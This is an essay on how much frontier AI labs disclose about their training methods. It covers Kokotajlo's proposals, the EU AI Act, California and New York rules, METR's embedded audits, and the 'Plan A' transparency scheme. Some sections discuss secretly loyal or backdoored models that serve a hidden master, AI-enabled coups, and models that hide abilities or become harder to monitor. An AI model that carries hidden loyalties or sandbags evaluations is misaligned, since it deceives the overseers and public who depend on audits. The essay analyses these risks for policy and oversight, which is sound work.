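Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

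The comparison works better for governments than for companies. OpenAI probably can't spy on Anthropic as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a competitor could still learn something new from an announcement. His claim about the race also looks less certain than it did in 2025. Labs that pause training and discuss common limits aren't racing as hard as they can, so news of a rival's breakthrough could still make them speed up.

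He proposes a compromise in which chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would publish the best results of their internal systems and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally, and let employees criticise the safety case without having their posts vetted. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in these policies than in the argument for them.

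Almost everything on Kokotajlo's list is progress information, safety information or access to a model. A lab could provide all of this without publishing its training data, architecture or reinforcement-learning methods. Kokotajlo also doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. His argument is therefore a strong objection to keeping models secret but only a weak one to withholding those technical details.

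Access for ten thousand people would be the hardest part to do safely. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen or abused in a year, that would happen to about ten accounts a year. A lab could close those accounts when it noticed, whereas it couldn't revoke access to stolen weights, but someone might do a lot of damage first with an unreleased model that is good at hacking. Distillation would also be a risk, as Anthropic's accusations about fraudulent accounts suggest.

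Letting employees speak is easier, but labs don't always allow it. In November 2026 some DeepMind researchers in Britain were protesting against a contract clause that bars them from criticising Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google had removed the lifetime term for new employees, and an executive had told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, but it remained in existing contracts. Barring criticism doesn't protect training methods, and it discourages the people best placed to warn about a secret project from speaking.

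### Models with a hidden master

A group that wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. They could also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, according to Forethought's summary of the paper.

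Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where someone deliberately makes a model advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. A company executive might, for example, train a model to give honest advice on most subjects but protect him from investigations. If a government then used the model to draft documents and write software, he would have influence in every office that relied on it.

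The Foundation for American Innovation distinguishes a secret loyalty from a backdoor, in which a specific trigger makes a model take some hidden action. A secretly loyal model helps its master whenever an opportunity arises, so a tester has no single trigger to look for. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a broader definition that also includes loyalties with narrow triggers.

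Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits that examine only a model's answers can miss them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This case shows that a widely used model can give one person special treatment, though it doesn't prove a secret loyalty, because a model could pick up that habit without anyone intending it.

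The threat of a secret loyalty in a model gives outsiders a reason to want information about the methods used to train it, because the evidence may be in the training data or the weights. A published description of the method wouldn't help much, because whoever added the loyalty would leave it out, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training and compare the results. Auditors would need the actual data, training records and weights, which a lab can show them without showing its rivals.

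Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, rules against misuse, and giving several parties access to frontier systems so that no group has it exclusively. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires a lab to publish its methods either.

### What universities lose

Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. For years companies promised the academics they hired that they could keep publishing, and university researchers built on their papers. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how this exchange weakened after ChatGPT's release. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, told him that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". Academics may spend months rediscovering what a lab already knows, or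 study a problem in an old design that frontier models no longer have.

Companies can also ignore a good idea that outsiders would have developed. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simplified type of processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because the company had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and developed it with government money, and almost every smartphone now contains a RISC processor. If IBM had kept the idea completely secret, someone else might have thought of it, but probably later.

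The Next Web quotes a startup founder who doubted that, under the new rules, DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That may be too pessimistic, because the embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI. Nolan reports that DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other projects, including Gemini, which threatens such work in a different way.

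Academics can study more than they could in 2024, including open-weight models only months behind the frontier and one of the most important recent training methods, which DeepSeek published. But studying an open model can't show them whether a closed lab's newest system has a problem of its own.

### Would publishing methods spread power?

One reply is that people can benefit from AI without knowing how it was made. Billions of people use electricity without owning a power station, and a lab that sells its best model cheaply to everyone spreads the benefits widely. OpenAI's founders similarly decided that sharing the benefits of AI didn't require sharing the science. But the lab controls how much access customers have. It can raise the price, refuse a customer, or, in the case that worries Kokotajlo most, keep its strongest model for itself.

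Publishing methods may also do little for people without large computers. Even at Stanford, which is relatively rich, researchers told the university's AI institute that they didn't have enough computing power for their doctoral theses. Suppose the leading lab has 100,000 chips, a competitor has 80,000 and a university has 100. If the leader published a technique that doubled what each chip can do, the competitor would gain the equivalent of 80,000 chips and the university would gain the equivalent of 100.

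| | Leading lab | Competitor | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective chips if the technique is secret | 200,000 | 80,000 | 100 |
| Effective chips if the leader publishes it | 200,000 | 160,000 | 200 |

Publishing halves the leader's advantage, from 2.5 times to 1.25 times over its competitor and from 2,000 times to 1,000 times over the university. Open methods can therefore help prevent one company from dominating the others, but they leave nearly all the power with a few companies. Universities would gain much more from public computing centres, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was urging US lawmakers to fund in 2024.

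How much this matters depends on how quickly power accumulates. The Interconnects essay argues for a completely open training process because more people would understand AI and could help develop it. It also says that a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely and that companies will probably gain power gradually, which would leave time for published methods to spread and new competitors to raise money. If Kokotajlo is right that a lab could automate its research within months, most competitors would have no time to use a published method, and the public would mainly need to know that the lab had such a system.

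Spreading dangerous abilities does not put them under democratic control. If a published technique lets thousands of people turn an open-weight model into a capable hacking tool, no company has a monopoly on it, but voters and courts can't control it either. They can at least regulate a company, because it has an address and a board of directors, provided they know what it has built.

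## Telling regulators and auditors but not the public

A lab that fears its rivals could still show regulators and auditors the technical details it withholds from everyone else. This would give outsiders some check on the lab without giving competitors its methods. The arrangement depends on finding people who understand the details and will neither leak them nor go easy on the lab.

### Research without the weights

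Shevlane (2022) uses the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system without giving them a copy. The model usually runs on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive results, while the developer limits what they can do and stops them from altering the system. Earlier debates about publication had mostly been about which information to share. Shevlane thought that controlling information had limited effect, and pointed out that software is also a tool, which people can use without owning it.

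An ordinary chatbot account lets people use a model without revealing its technical details, but a safety researcher needs more access. If she suspects that a model is hiding an ability, she could test it, have the lab's servers train it briefly on similar questions, and test it again to see whether its score jumps. She could also send the lab a program that measures the model's internal activity while it answers. The lab could give her the results without sharing the weights or how it trained the model. But if the model learned to hide the ability because of the rewards used in training, she probably couldn't find that out without seeing those rewards.

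*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies the kinds of access that researchers might need and examines which ones earlier studies used most. It recommends giving outsiders the minimum access their research requires. This limits the spread of dangerous abilities, but someone has to decide what access a study needs before it starts, without knowing what it will find.

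Access is also easier to take back than information, because a lab can close a researcher's account but can't undo the disclosure of a training method.

### Three readers under EU law

*Article 53* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must give the public a summary of the training content.

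The Act also lets developers protect trade secrets when they deal with business customers. Article 53 has no such exception for regulators, who must keep any trade secrets they receive confidential. Developers who release a model's weights and architecture under a free licence must still give the public a summary, but they don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and customers unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

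Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of these documents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, turns the lists into a form with a column for each kind of reader. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main training choices. A rival would learn almost nothing from the form's sample answer, in which a developer starts with random weights, trains with a standard algorithm, and then makes ten passes over data on human preferences.

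The AI Office can ask for more than the form contains, but only what it needs for its legal tasks, and it has to state the purpose of its request. It therefore can't collect every recipe in case one turns out to matter.

The public summary covers only training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must give the size of the data within broad ranges, list the large public datasets, and name its web crawlers and the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from. It must also disclose whether it trained on data from its own users. The Commission varied the required detail by type of source to protect trade secrets. Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model in the EU, though they have until August 2027 for models already on sale in August 2025.

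Most companies were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models by then.

The duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

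The Office sent its first requests later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. A second set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named its recipients.

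By November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI has told the public little about how Astra's design affects monitoring. It could now tell the Commission more without publishing details that would help another company copy the design.

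### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about risk and requires developers to disclose little about their methods. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it is strictest for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

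Other information goes only to officials. The large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through the state's public-records law. The duty to report on internal use also covers models that are never released to customers.

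A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance, but an investigator might later see the full version, including anything the company removed merely because it was embarrassing.

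New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

### Following one number

Suppose a lab trains a model with 3.4 × 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that any model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, and the lab has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass that threshold. The Commission may therefore know about the model before training ends. After release, the AI Office can request the figure to two significant digits. A national authority gets only the order of magnitude, 10^26, which covers a tenfold range, and business customers and the public aren't given the figure at all.

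| Rule or arrangement | Who learns the training compute | Who learns about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Nobody | The public, in outline, by the release date |
| EU documentation | The AI Office precisely and national authorities roughly, both on request | Both, on request; business customers learn the types of source and how the developer processed the data |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody, though a frontier model must have used more than 10^26 operations | Nobody |
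| California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data | Nobody | The public, in general terms, by the release date |
| METR's autumn study at Anthropic | METR, for many parts of training, during the study | METR, mainly how efficiently Anthropic used the data |

METR learned more than any regulator is likely to learn from a standard form, and did so while Anthropic was still developing the models. But METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic could have refused.

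### Auditors by invitation

In September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's six evaluators are already working inside Anthropic. In a post carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR's heavily redacted autumn report illustrates well why evaluators are useful, because reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

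OpenAI may find its pledge harder to keep if its staff are afraid to talk. One of the safety researchers it dismissed that autumn said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. An evaluator working in the company's offices learns much less if employees don't know what they are allowed to tell her.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. An auditor could be of very little use if it only checks whether a company followed its own procedures, since the procedures may be bad. A stronger accord would entitle the auditor to examine unreleased models and to publish any disagreement with the company.

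### Letting everyone see the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI, proposed an arms-control agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Each country would let the other see its research, and they would discuss anything either found alarming and perhaps ban it.

The project calls this "total research transparency". According to Planned Obsolescence, everyone could run the same experiments as a lab's researchers and see roughly anything they can see, such as training code, architecture designs or charts of how models improve with scale. The weights would stay secure, even from the labs' own researchers, and customer data would stay private.

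Keeping the weights secret while publishing the code is possible because weights take up far more space. The plan would limit what leaves a research data centre to about one megabyte a second and record all of it publicly. A long description of a training method might fill one megabyte, so it could get out in a second. At one byte per weight, copying out a model with 2.8 trillion weights would take about 32 days, even using the entire connection. A thief might try to disguise the weights as research reports, but the transfer would still take weeks and be publicly recorded.

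The project favors wider disclosure mainly because it would help governments regulate better. If only a lab's employees know what is happening, officials have to rely on experts who work for the company they are regulating. Under Plan A, academics and rival labs could check a safety argument for themselves. They could also search the training records for secret loyalties or signs that a company was breaking the agreement.

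Plan A would also weaken the incentive to race. Today, a lab that develops a more efficient but less readable way for models to reason can gain an advantage over its competitors. If all its competitors could copy the method immediately, the lab would make its own model harder to monitor and gain almost nothing.

The plan has major drawbacks. Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR and likes the plan, says it would mean "strong-arming" powerful companies into wiping out most of their valuable intellectual property. The United States would give up much of its lead over China, and probably some of its advantage in computing power, which the plan also regulates. The AI Futures Project expects published algorithms to help covert projects that ignore the agreement. It also worries that companies might avoid studying their models' misbehaviour if they couldn't keep embarrassing results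 private.

A lab that published everything on its own would face these drawbacks without getting most of the benefits, because its methods would reach developers who had agreed to no limits and it would learn nothing about theirs. Plan A is therefore a poor guide to what one lab should do today. But it weakens the argument that a more dangerous technology always needs more secrecy, because two governments that could inspect each other's computers would have less to fear from a published method. If governments could agree to such inspections, the best policy might be to publish more as models improve.

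The METR author expects governments to settle for something more limited, based on outside audits.

### Can regulators use what they receive?

The AI Office has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

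METR's autumn study took about 28 weeks of one person's work to answer a few questions about one company. At that rate, a regulator that did the same at five companies twice a year would need about 275 weeks of work a year, or roughly six full-time specialists. Any large government can afford that, but it would be harder to find six people who understand frontier training and would rather work for a regulator than a lab. A regulator might also get less help from a company it could fine than METR got from Anthropic.

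Simpler documents also take time to check. Blankvoort and colleagues divided the quality of a training-data summary into 242 measures. Applying them all to summaries from 30 companies would require more than 7,000 judgements, and the regulator would still know only whether the summaries were clear and complete, not whether they were true.

Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, make a similar complaint in an open letter that Uuk describes. They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much compute a lab has used. An official given a compute figure of 3.4 × 10^26 could compare it with records of the lab's chips and electricity use, but only if she can get those records and knows how to read them.

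### Can auditors stay independent?

Peter Wildeford, who wants more disclosure, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". An outside auditor is supposed to fix this, but a lab can influence an auditor without paying it. METR is funded by donations, but it also relies on free use of the labs' models for engineering and research as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator can't do its job without access to the models, so it has a reason to avoid offending the companies.

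METR has criticised Anthropic publicly at least twice in 2026 and still got more access afterwards. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was presenting itself as the lab that welcomes scrutiny, and a different company might have stopped inviting METR. Outsiders also can't see any criticism that an auditor decided not to write.

Governments could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditors themselves, so that labs couldn't replace them with friendlier ones. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act if the developer's answers are inadequate. The same article lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

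Confidentiality can make even an independent auditor worse at its job. During the work on METR's Frontier Risk Report, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence for months, according to Planned Obsolescence. When the restrictions ended and METR could talk to more people, those people raised a whole set of considerations that the small group had missed. In METR's first test from inside a company, only one employee knew the details, and for three weeks he had to keep them from his own manager in meetings.

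The public also has to trust that regulators act on what they learn. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. Regulators could partly meet this objection by publishing which companies they questioned, on what subjects, and whether the answers satisfied them. This would reveal very little about the companies' training methods.

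### More people who could leak

Sharing a method with auditors makes a leak more likely, but a few auditors add little to the number of people who already know it. If 1,000 employees at a lab understand a method and the lab explains it to six auditors, the number of people who could reveal it rises by 0.6%. The auditors may also have less opportunity than the employees to profit from it, since most auditors aren't about to join a competitor.

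The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public. If auditors worked inside a secure area and published redacted reports, it guessed that 47% would leak, mainly because researchers would still leave work knowing the methods. Confining researchers to the site and cutting off their outside communication would reduce this to about 14%. The project admits it has no security expertise, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if the 47% is even roughly right, a lab that keeps auditors out for fear of leaks would prevent only a small part of the leakage.

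A regulator's files are a bigger risk than any one lab's, because a single break-in could expose secrets from every lab. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect what they receive, but even the labs can't reliably keep out the most capable state hackers. The EU also limits the damage a break-in could do by leaving most of the documentation with the developer until the AI Office asks for it.
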